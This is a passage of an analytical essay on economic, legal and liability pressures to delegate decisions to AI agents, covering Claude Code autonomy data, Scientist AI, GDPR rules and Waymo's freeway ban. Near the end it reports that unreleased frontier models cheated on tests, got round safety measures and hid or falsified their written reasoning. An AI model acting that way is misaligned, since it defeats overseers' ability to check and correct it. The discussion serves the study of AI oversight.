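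A much milder version needs no hidden preferences. If a shop asks a capable AI how to spend less on purchasing, the AI may well suggest that it place the routine orders itself. That advice could be honest and correct, and the owner could still refuse it. A human consultant might give the same advice, so this version would add little to the economic argument. Another of Armstrong's readers wondered how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. That concern fits the retail and cooling cases better than Armstrong's scenario does.

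### Three meanings of agency

These arguments use the word "agent" for at least three different things:

- A system may act without approval. Google's cooling program does this when it changes the settings of a data centre, although the company built it on networks that had learned to predict energy use from old records.
- Developers may train a system on the results of its actions. They did this with YouTube's recommendations and with AlphaGo, and either program could leave the final choice to a person.
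- A system may pursue lasting goals, which it keeps from one task to the next and tries to protect from interference. Tallinn feared this when he imagined someone connecting a powerful predictor to a loop with a single measurable goal.

The economic argument directly supports letting systems act without human approval, because skipping approval saves time and wages. It also gives developers a reason to train systems on results whenever this makes a better product, whether they sell it as a tool or as an agent.

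The economic argument gives much less support to the claim that agents will have lasting goals. A firm that gives an agent a two-day programming job wants it to work towards the same goal for two days, then stop and take on the next job. An agent that kept pursuing the old goal would be a nuisance at best, so the firm has a commercial reason to avoid one. That reason weakens as jobs get longer. An agent that ran a company for ten years would need goals that lasted ten years, and the company's owners would need to be able to change them. Training on results might also produce lasting goals that nobody asked for, but whether it does depends on how training works, which the economic argument doesn't address.

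Early language models gave some evidence that the power to act can come without extreme goals. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion from April 2023, a participant recalled a well-known warning about an enchanted broom. Told to fill a cauldron, the broom floods the room, because more water makes it ever more certain that the cauldron is full. The participant expected that a language model controlling a robot would simply fill the cauldron and stop, since models already understood most requests as people meant them. Another participant warned that a model could also learn deception from its training text. These models were far less capable than today's, so their good behaviour doesn't show that the power to act will always come without extreme goals.

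### How language models became agents

In the same discussion, one participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing AI that generates text and images on request. But the participant thought Gwern seemed to be proving right in the end, because developers were turning this AI into agents as fast as they could.

Developers turned language models into agents with a loop much like Tallinn's master function. A language model predicts text, which can include commands that a computer can run. A surrounding program gives the model a task and prompts it for the next command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and prompts the model again, until the model outputs that the task is finished. The same model would be a tool if the program showed each command to a person instead of running it.

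This history fits Gwern's economic argument better than the one about learning. Language models got most of their general ability from predicting text that people had already written, and developers rushed to make them act only afterwards. The argument about learning implied that a tool trained on a fixed set of data would be less capable than agents that chose their own. Gwern's essay now includes a note on how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make language models better at acting, so both kinds of training have contributed.

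The Remote Labor Index measures how often these agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, helped by better software around the model. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026.

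Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project. The client could have an agent try it first and hire the freelancer only if the result is not good enough. If running the agent and checking its work costs $25, the client saves money on average when the agent succeeds more than 12.5% of the time.

| Best agent on the index | Projects done well enough | Average saving per project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −$20.00 |
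| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $6.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $57.60 |

In this example, handing over the project went from a clear waste of money to a good bargain in about a year. The client must still be able to recognise a bad result. The index measures what agents can do rather than what people let them do.

### How often people let agents act

Some of the best evidence on that comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until recently, by default it asked for permission before it acted. Each request let the user choose between Karnofsky's two kinds of program, by treating the next command as a suggestion or letting the agent carry it out.

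Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something went wrong.

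The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth. Better models alone should have caused jumps when they were released, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably played a part. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

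Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

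Anthropic found that by the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. A quarter of the sessions in which a person worked with Claude Code directly started in a mode that skipped these requests. In August the company made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In this mode, another AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps.

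Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether they were, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

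Only six testers refused a command that the automatic check had allowed. Requiring both human and automatic approval would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting people throughout every session. By the break-even rule, the case for adding the human check is very weak. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own company's data might well do better.

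Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the difference. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker looks for cases the check misses.

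Users were far more attentive when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, and they rejected 39% of the plans. They no longer decided on most individual commands, but they still decided what the agent should try to do. Users can still switch back to approving each action by pressing two keys, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

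## Whether predictors and bounded services could be enough

Some sceptics expect software to take over nearly all work in limited pieces, and doubt that this requires broad agents with lasting goals or must lead to them. For example, a Claude Code user who lets the agent work alone for an hour has delegated many small decisions, but the agent's job ends with the task.

### Many services instead of one agent

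*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which a large collection of AI services can do any task that people can. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that performs a task and delivers a limited result, using limited resources and time. A program that translated better than any human and knew a great deal of history and engineering would still be a service, because it would return a text and stop.

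The collection of services must also handle work that nobody has automated yet. Drexler argues that developing software is itself a set of tasks that software can increasingly perform. A shop that starts selling flowers could ask a development service for a program that forecasts demand for goods that wilt within a week, and test the program before using it, so it wouldn't need an agent that can learn any trade.

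Drexler counts agents as one kind of service and doesn't deny that firms will use them. But he argues that an all-purpose agent would offer no compelling extra value, and that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The second claim fits the earlier game about dropping checks, where speed mattered only if it won business. A board that spends one week a year choosing among plans prepared by software delays the company by only about 2% of the year.

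The problem arises when a business links the services. Suppose a shop's purchasing passes through ten services that each take a minute, and a person spends five minutes on each of the nine handovers between them. People then account for 45 of the 55 minutes, so the shop has a strong reason to link the services directly. The linked system would run all of the shop's purchasing, even though each service still had only a small task.

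Drexler argues that a system of bounded services need not behave like one agent with one goal, but he lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study. People could also lose control without any single agent taking it. In Critch's "production web" scenario, they lose it to a network of automated companies, and the scenario is just as plausible if each company consists of services.

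One reader of Drexler's report objected that services might be enough for the productive economy but not for a person who simply wants more money. That person would pay a lot for an agent told to earn it by any means it could find. Drexler later accepted that dangerous superintelligent agents might arise quite easily in a world of AI services, and that there might be no way to avoid this. His argument shows that full automation doesn't require a general agent, but not that nobody will build one.

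Events since 2019 have supported about half of Drexler's picture. Developers built very general models that can each translate, write code and draft purchase orders. But they mostly sell these models for tasks that end, as a service does. In 2023, he thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

### Where the intelligence comes from

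In a 2023 reply to Gwern's argument for agents, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a part that isn't an agent. This part is a large model trained to predict text, which he calls an "intelligence forklift". Developers then add a light "adapter" that turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader. For models like GPT-3.5, he estimated that the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computing work. Barak doesn't deny that people will build agents, or claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

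Barak reasons that a model can learn from existing text without waiting for anything to happen, so a developer can run trillions of learning steps. He uses the figure of 3.6 trillion. If each of those steps required an action and a one-second wait for the result, training would take about 114,000 years.

Running copies in parallel helps when results arrive quickly. A million copies would cut those 114,000 years to about six weeks, which is why programs can learn so much from practice games, or from writing code that a computer tests at once. If each result took a week, as it might for a shop's orders, even a million copies would need about 69,000 years. Barak's reasoning is therefore strongest for slow, real-world decisions. His 99.9% figure describes the models of 2023, and developers have since used reinforcement learning much more.

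Even if the figure still held, it would make agents more likely. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model, with 99.9% going to the predictor and the remaining $100,000 to the adapter. A company that sold the predictor only as an adviser would already have paid for almost everything an agent needs, and so would each of its rivals.

Barak's view is more encouraging about oversight. If the predictor supplies nearly all of an agent's intelligence, the people who check the agent can use a tool built on the same predictor, which can draw on about as much knowledge as the agent. That would help with Christiano's worry that people will no longer be able to evaluate the plans AI systems propose, but only if the tool's answers were honest.

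### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, is trying to build a predictor that people could trust in this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and propose three uses for it: helping with scientific research, blocking dangerous actions by AI agents, and helping researchers develop even more capable AI safely. In scientific research, for example, it could suggest experiments by predicting which result would best distinguish between two theories.

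Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three stages:

1. Software rewrites the training material to separate what people said from what is true. If a newspaper claims that a bridge is unsafe, the system records that the newspaper made the claim on a certain date. Measurements and mathematical proofs can go in directly as facts.
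2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given all this evidence. It has to consider "the bridge is unsafe" as one possible explanation of the article, along with others such as a reporter's mistake. Another component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements for the predictor to assess, much as a scientist sets out the steps of an argument.
3. Separate code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the predictor how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

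An ordinary language model learns to write what a person would have written, which can include flattery and lies. Scientist AI is supposed to learn why people write what they do. If someone asks it whether a bridge is safe, it should then give its own estimate instead of imitating a newspaper report.

Its developers must also never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose a bank would fail if the predictor warned of failure, because customers would withdraw their money, but would survive if the predictor called it sound. Either forecast would be accurate. A program rewarded for its accuracy after release might learn to give whichever forecast made events easier to predict, like the exaggerated coin-flip forecast described earlier. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and people could inspect the code that chose between the two forecasts.

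The last stage compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the chance of harm is 1% without an answer and 3% with one, answering roughly triples the odds, so a system set to block anything that at least doubles them would withhold the answer. But a hundred answers that each raised the odds by 1% would all pass, and together they could raise the odds about 2.7-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that risks can build up and that a working system would need a separate limit on the total.

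### How far the safety case goes

The 2026 paper also contains a proof about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It starts from all the predictors that training might begin with and groups them by how well they fit the data. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C the most by which training can multiply a group's share. Then

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

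If R were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be no more than one in a million.

The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies to each user. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make them all.

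They offer this number only to give a sense of scale. It depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which the proof doesn't make. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate this harm in every conversation, R would be at least one in a million, however many conversations there were. Bengio and colleagues think training wouldn't particularly favour such flaws, because it never rewards the predictor for causing an outcome. They concede that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Tests could show that R is too large but can't show on their own that it is small enough.

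*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and that the method has practical and theoretical weaknesses. The 2026 paper answers part of this criticism by explaining why training shouldn't create hidden goals. It doesn't cover unintentional errors, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the predictor.

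Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper lists what the software that rewrites the training material must achieve, but doesn't give a complete method for doing it. LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to the project in September 2026. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to screen the actions of other companies' AI systems.

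### A safe predictor in a market for agents

Even if Scientist AI works exactly as Bengio hopes, companies could still prefer agents and use the predictor to build them, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out its suggestion, report the result and ask again. This is essentially the loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues think technical safeguards, tight security and laws are needed to prevent this.

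LawZero also intends to go beyond prediction. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the system to agents as a current research direction.

A predictor that is good at blocking harmful actions could also encourage delegation, because it can make a risky agent worth using. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 on each task but causes $10,000 of damage once in every hundred tasks. The firm won't use it, because it loses about $50 a task on average. If the firm adds a predictor that blocks nine out of ten of the damaging actions, along with 5% of the harmless ones, the average damage falls from $100 a task to $10. The savings fall only to about $47, so the agent now earns the firm about $37 a task.

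That may be a good result, since the firm suffers less damage than it would from using the agent without the check. But Scientist AI would then probably spread alongside agents rather than replace them.

Bengio and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to keep favouring more autonomous AI, and they think only global coordination can prevent this. They hope a safer source of the same benefits would make coordination easier. If agents would bring a country 100 units of benefit and it had no substitute, it would give up all 100 by agreeing not to use them. If a predictor could supply 70 of those units, the country would give up only 30. Each country would still be tempted to break the agreement, but less strongly.

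### Narrow goals and short lists of options

Even a system that acts may have limited goals. An agent can maximise its expected payoff (or expected utility) without having goals that cover the whole world or the distant future. Such an agent may be an exception to a common argument in AI safety, which is that a capable agent will seek ever more resources because extra money or computing power makes almost any goal a little more likely to succeed.

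However, capping an agent's score isn't enough to stop it from trying to increase that score. If a program's score is the chance that a shop doesn't run out of a product, it can't exceed 100%, but one more box in the storeroom always raises it slightly, so the program would never stop adding boxes.

Charging for storage solves this. Suppose a stockout costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening with no spare boxes. Each spare box cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was and costs $5 to store. The first box avoids an expected loss of $90, the second $9 and the third only 90 cents. The program orders two, because a third would cost more to store than it saves.

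The charge works only while the program can't avoid it. If the program could hide boxes in a neighbour's warehouse for free, it would. A limited goal therefore works best with a limited set of actions. A conventional chess program can only choose among legal moves, so it will never try to hack the computer or upset its opponent, and it still plays better than any human. An agent that can type any command into a computer isn't limited in this way.

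Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that AI systems built on expected utility theory are confined to "small worlds" like these. He thinks this makes alignment concerns less urgent, and that the problems are better described as matters of safety. This is a fair description of software that reorders stock, but it fits language models less well, since they can do many kinds of work for which nobody wrote down a utility function.

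Limits can also cover how a program earns its profit. A trading firm could train one program purely for profit, then train a second to copy the first whenever its choice is legal and to make no trade otherwise. If the first program would choose an illegal trade 2% of the time, and those occasions are no more valuable than the rest, the second keeps 98% of the profit. However, the firm has to pay for two rounds of training and needs a way to recognise illegal trades. The firm learns its profits every day, but a court may take years to rule on whether a trade was legal.

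A participant in an online discussion of Gwern's essay, who worked in high-frequency trading, thought the industry had some of the most autonomous AI in use, although it wasn't very sophisticated. The firms have removed people from individual decisions, but they tightly restrict what the software may do.

Such restrictions have to work. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. If they had grown steadily, an automatic cap of $150 million would have stopped the faulty system after about a minute.

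Another participant suspected that trading was a special case, because narrow programs can do the whole job and their limits are easy to state. For example, a computer can check whether a position exceeds a size cap. A rule against an AI manager misleading suppliers or exhausting the staff would be much harder to write and to check.

### How much profit a limited program can earn

Many businesses may be able to get most of the available profit from a limited program. Google kept its cooling system within narrow limits and still reported large savings. Each further power a firm gives its software tends to add less profit and create more ways for the software to cause expensive problems.

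Suppose a retailer can let a program choose order sizes, choose both order sizes and prices, or choose both and also sign any contract. The table gives the yearly gain from each arrangement and the expected loss from serious mistakes, first with the retailer's current model and then with a better one that cuts those losses by 80%.

| What the program controls | Gain | Expected loss, present model | Net, present model | Net, better model |
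|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order sizes | $80,000 | $2,000 | $78,000 | $79,600 |
| Order sizes and prices | $95,000 | $5,000 | $90,000 | $94,000 |
| Order sizes, prices and any contract | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $95,000 |

With the present model, the retailer should let the program set order sizes and prices but not sign contracts. The retailer then gives up 5% of the possible gain and avoids most of the risk. No law or ethical rule is needed to keep the program limited, because a program with wider powers would earn the retailer less.

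With the better model, giving the system the widest powers earns the retailer slightly more, an extra $1,000 a year. The retailer might reasonably turn that down, since it can't estimate the losses that precisely and a single bad contract could ruin it. But people who limit a system only because mistakes are expensive will loosen the limit as mistakes become rarer. The trader similarly expected systems to gain autonomy smoothly as they proved capable and safe.

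## Where law, liability and public trust keep people in the decision

The retailer with the better model could decide alone to let its program sign contracts. A bank, a hospital or a taxi company often needs a regulator, an insurer or its customers to agree first. Some sceptics think these groups decide how far delegation goes, and that the accuracy of the models matters much less.

### Why adoption could take decades

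*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two computer scientists, makes this case and has become a standard reference for it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" although both transformed the economy. They use the word to describe present AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

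The prediction depends on separating three processes: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and other people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A model can improve within months, while a hospital may need years to test a product, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do. High scores on exams and benchmarks do little to speed adoption, because they measure progress in methods, not whether a product is useful.

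Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can stay in control without approving every action. Designers can restrict a system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-outs, much as Google did with its cooling program. On this view, people could delegate far more decisions under existing institutions and still be in charge.

Events in 2026 fit the essay better in some fields than in others. Programmers handed work to agents within months, helped by the fact that they needed no licence and can usually undo a bad change. Driverless taxis spread much more slowly, but their pace has picked up. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. It added about 50 million more in the next three months, nearly a quarter of its previous total, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents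 by 82%* (2026). A slow start is poor evidence that the later stages will be slow.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, objects on similar grounds. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but not that this shows AI resembles earlier technologies. It still finds the essay's policy conclusions plausible, though for nearly the opposite reason. Because AI is abnormal, it argues, slowing down work on defences would be dangerous. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell adds that its argument doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

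### What the law requires of the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have a legal effect on them or affect them about as seriously, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It makes exceptions where the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A company relying on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

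Britain kept this rule when it left the EU. *UK data reforms unpacked*, by lawyers at Freshfields, describes it as largely prohibiting such decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, with full effect from 5 February 2026. For most personal data, a British firm may now let software take significant decisions by itself, but it must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

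The change moves human involvement from before the decision to after it, which saves a lot of work. Suppose an employer sifts 10,000 job applications a year and none of the old exceptions applies. If a recruiter has to spend five minutes on each application, the work takes 833 hours. If software decides and 2% of applicants ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take 100 hours.

A firm that keeps a recruiter in the process must also show that the recruiter plays a meaningful part in the decision. Under the new Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far automated profiling produced the result. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions written with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be more than a token gesture and should be timely and competent.

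The law gives the state more latitude. British police, for example, can withhold the usual safeguards to protect an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, apparently even if that person never uses the opportunity.

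Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For most uses, the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so one person could lawfully supervise thousands of them. But for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

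These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards that firms would need were not ready.

None of these rules requires evidence that the person improves the decision, and the experiments described earlier show that people often don't. Article 14 comes closest, because it treats excessive trust as a design problem. But the right to contest a decision has a purpose beyond accuracy. A Dutch parent wrongly accused of welfare fraud needed someone with the authority to hear their case, regardless of the algorithm's average error rate.

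### Do rules loosen because of competition?

If competition pushes firms to drop human steps, it should also push governments to stop requiring them. The British reform partly fits this prediction. Businesses had lobbied on automated decisions for some time, according to Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use*, and Slaughter and May's *New AI law* describes the Act as meant to create a regime more favourable to innovation. Europe's proposed delay was part of a package intended to make its firms more competitive.

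But Chambers adds that the businesses often didn't realise the old law already allowed automated decisions, with human oversight required in some circumstances. Part of the pressure for reform therefore came from misunderstanding that law rather than from business lost because of it. A British company must still follow the European rule for its EU customers, so it gains less from the reform than a purely domestic one.

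In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened the state's roads to heavy driverless vehicles, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Manufacturers must first test with a safety driver and then without one, covering 500,000 miles at each stage for heavy vehicles and 50,000 for light ones. The same rules also give officials more control, letting police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and emergency officials order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

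Foreign competition may explain why the pressure on data rules has been stronger than the pressure on road rules. A software company can sell to British customers from a country with looser rules, but a taxi firm can't pick up passengers in San Francisco from Texas. A regulator of local services can therefore be strict without driving business elsewhere. For these services, *b* in the earlier game is small for the state even when it is large for the companies inside it. This is a conjecture from only a few cases.

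### Who pays for a rare disaster

Liability can keep a person in the decision even when no rule requires it. Suppose a human check costs a firm $300,000 a year, catches ordinary mistakes worth $180,000, and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000. The firm's records show a net loss of $120,000 a year because they count only the ordinary mistakes. The lower risk of disaster reduces expected damage by another $400,000 a year.

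Whether the firm keeps the check depends on the share of the damage it would have to pay. Let *r* be the ordinary savings, *c* the cost of the check, *d* the fall in the chance of a disaster, *D* the damage and *L* the firm's share. The check is worth keeping if

r + L × d × D > c.

| Share of the damage the firm pays | Yearly value of the check to the firm |
|---|---|
| All of it | $280,000 |
| 30% | Nothing either way |
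| 20% | −$40,000 |
| None | −$120,000 |

A firm with only $20 million can pay at most 20% of a $100 million loss, however strict the law is, so it will drop a check that a richer firm would keep. Compulsory insurance can close this gap. An insurer covering the full $100 million would expect to pay out $500,000 a year without the check and $100,000 with it, so it could charge a lower premium to a firm that keeps it. The insurer would have to verify that the firm kept the check, because a firm that pays the same premium either way has no reason to keep it.

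As with Knight Capital's safeguards, years of good results would be little evidence that dropping the check was safe, because a firm that dropped it would still have about a 95% chance of avoiding the disaster for ten years. Liability influences managers who consider losses they have never experienced, or whose insurers do.

Liability also depends on a court being able to find the owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that goes on publishing and collecting payments after all record of its owner is lost. Owners might also hide their connection to such software to avoid tax. Fagan suggests letting whoever first takes control of the software become its owner, with a bounty if it isn't worth owning otherwise. But a victim would have the same trouble finding the original owner as the tax office, and a bounty paid after an accident would come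 too late to make anyone careful.

Liability gives companies a reason to choose whichever causes less damage, people or machines. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did over the same distance. A taxi company that had to pay every claim would have a strong reason to remove the driver.

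### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's crash record is among the best evidence for delegating dangerous tasks to machines. Through March 2026, its cars had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 73%.

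The company's figures up to June, covering 271 million miles, show the same 82%. An outside study from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, supports them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and by late July it was restarting them, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Between the pause and the restart, it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed sections.

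Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Video of the encounter circulated widely.

The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" even though, as Waymo pointed out, there were no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV also stressed that the Burlingame incident followed earlier restrictions and fixes. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

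The regulator's caution is consistent with the statistics. Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets and leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers there.

Crash rates also measure harm that has already happened, while the DMV was worried that a car might hit road workers next time. Waymo's cars share software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and three cars entered the closure at Burlingame. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, other drivers may still read it correctly.

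Even the record on ordinary streets is too short to show how often rare disasters happen. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of deadly crash once every 100 million miles. Over 271 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 of these crashes, but there would be about a 7% chance of it having none. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

The regulator's order took back only part of what the state had delegated, in effect restoring human control where the evidence was weakest. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets without a driver, and can contact a human for advice in confusing situations. On freeways, the company still tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

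Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, although competition with its rivals might have pushed it to carry on. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it presumably also knew that a serious crash in Phoenix would make California less willing to lift the ban. A company can lose more by rushing than by waiting when customers and regulators in one city watch what happens in another.

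### Models too dangerous to release

The companies that build the most capable AI have been considering restricting it themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

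The sources said that training a model by rewarding it for passing tests also makes it better at cheating on them, including by getting round safety measures. They also said that researchers had relied on reading models' written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. One researcher said that if a model becomes much cleverer than the people checking it, it will be able to trick them.

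One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies that build them. Everyone else would then delegate less, but the companies could still hand their own research and programming to the models. The long delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe between invention and adoption would hardly apply, because the inventor and the first user would be the same firm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

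Competition is visible in this debate too. Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Based on the earlier game, one would expect this from a firm that wants to slow down, but not alone. The report relies on unnamed sources, and debating restraint is very different from practising it for years while a rival releases its model.

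### Which limits are likely to last

These cases are consistent with the argument about incentives, because a government has little reason to require a human reviewer unless firms would save money by removing one. But they refute the stronger claim that competition always removes people from decisions quickly, since California took a profitable service off the road within a week of two incidents in which nobody was hurt.

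Limits that depend on performance mostly just delay automation. The freeway ban ends when Waymo can show that its cars handle closures, and the mileage rules for new vehicles set out the steps for removing the safety driver. Liability works similarly. If a better model cut the chance of the $100 million disaster to a tenth, with and without the check, the check would lower the expected damage by $40,000 instead of $400,000, and even a firm that paid for all the damage would drop the check.

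This kind of delay can last indefinitely if nobody can produce the evidence. Waymo can send its cars past construction sites, with specialists at the wheel, until the DMV is satisfied. A company whose model may be hiding its reasoning has no equally convincing test, because a deceptive model would also behave well. For the strongest models, better ways of checking them may therefore matter more than further gains in capability.

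A right to be heard by a person could outlast any improvement in prediction, because somebody refused a job or a benefit may want that hearing even if the software is almost never wrong. But it would leave people handling a few contested cases while machines handled the rest.

It also lasts only as long as legislators want it to. The British Act lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining what counts as meaningful human involvement, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for them. A loose definition could keep a person involved in every decision while requiring very little of them.
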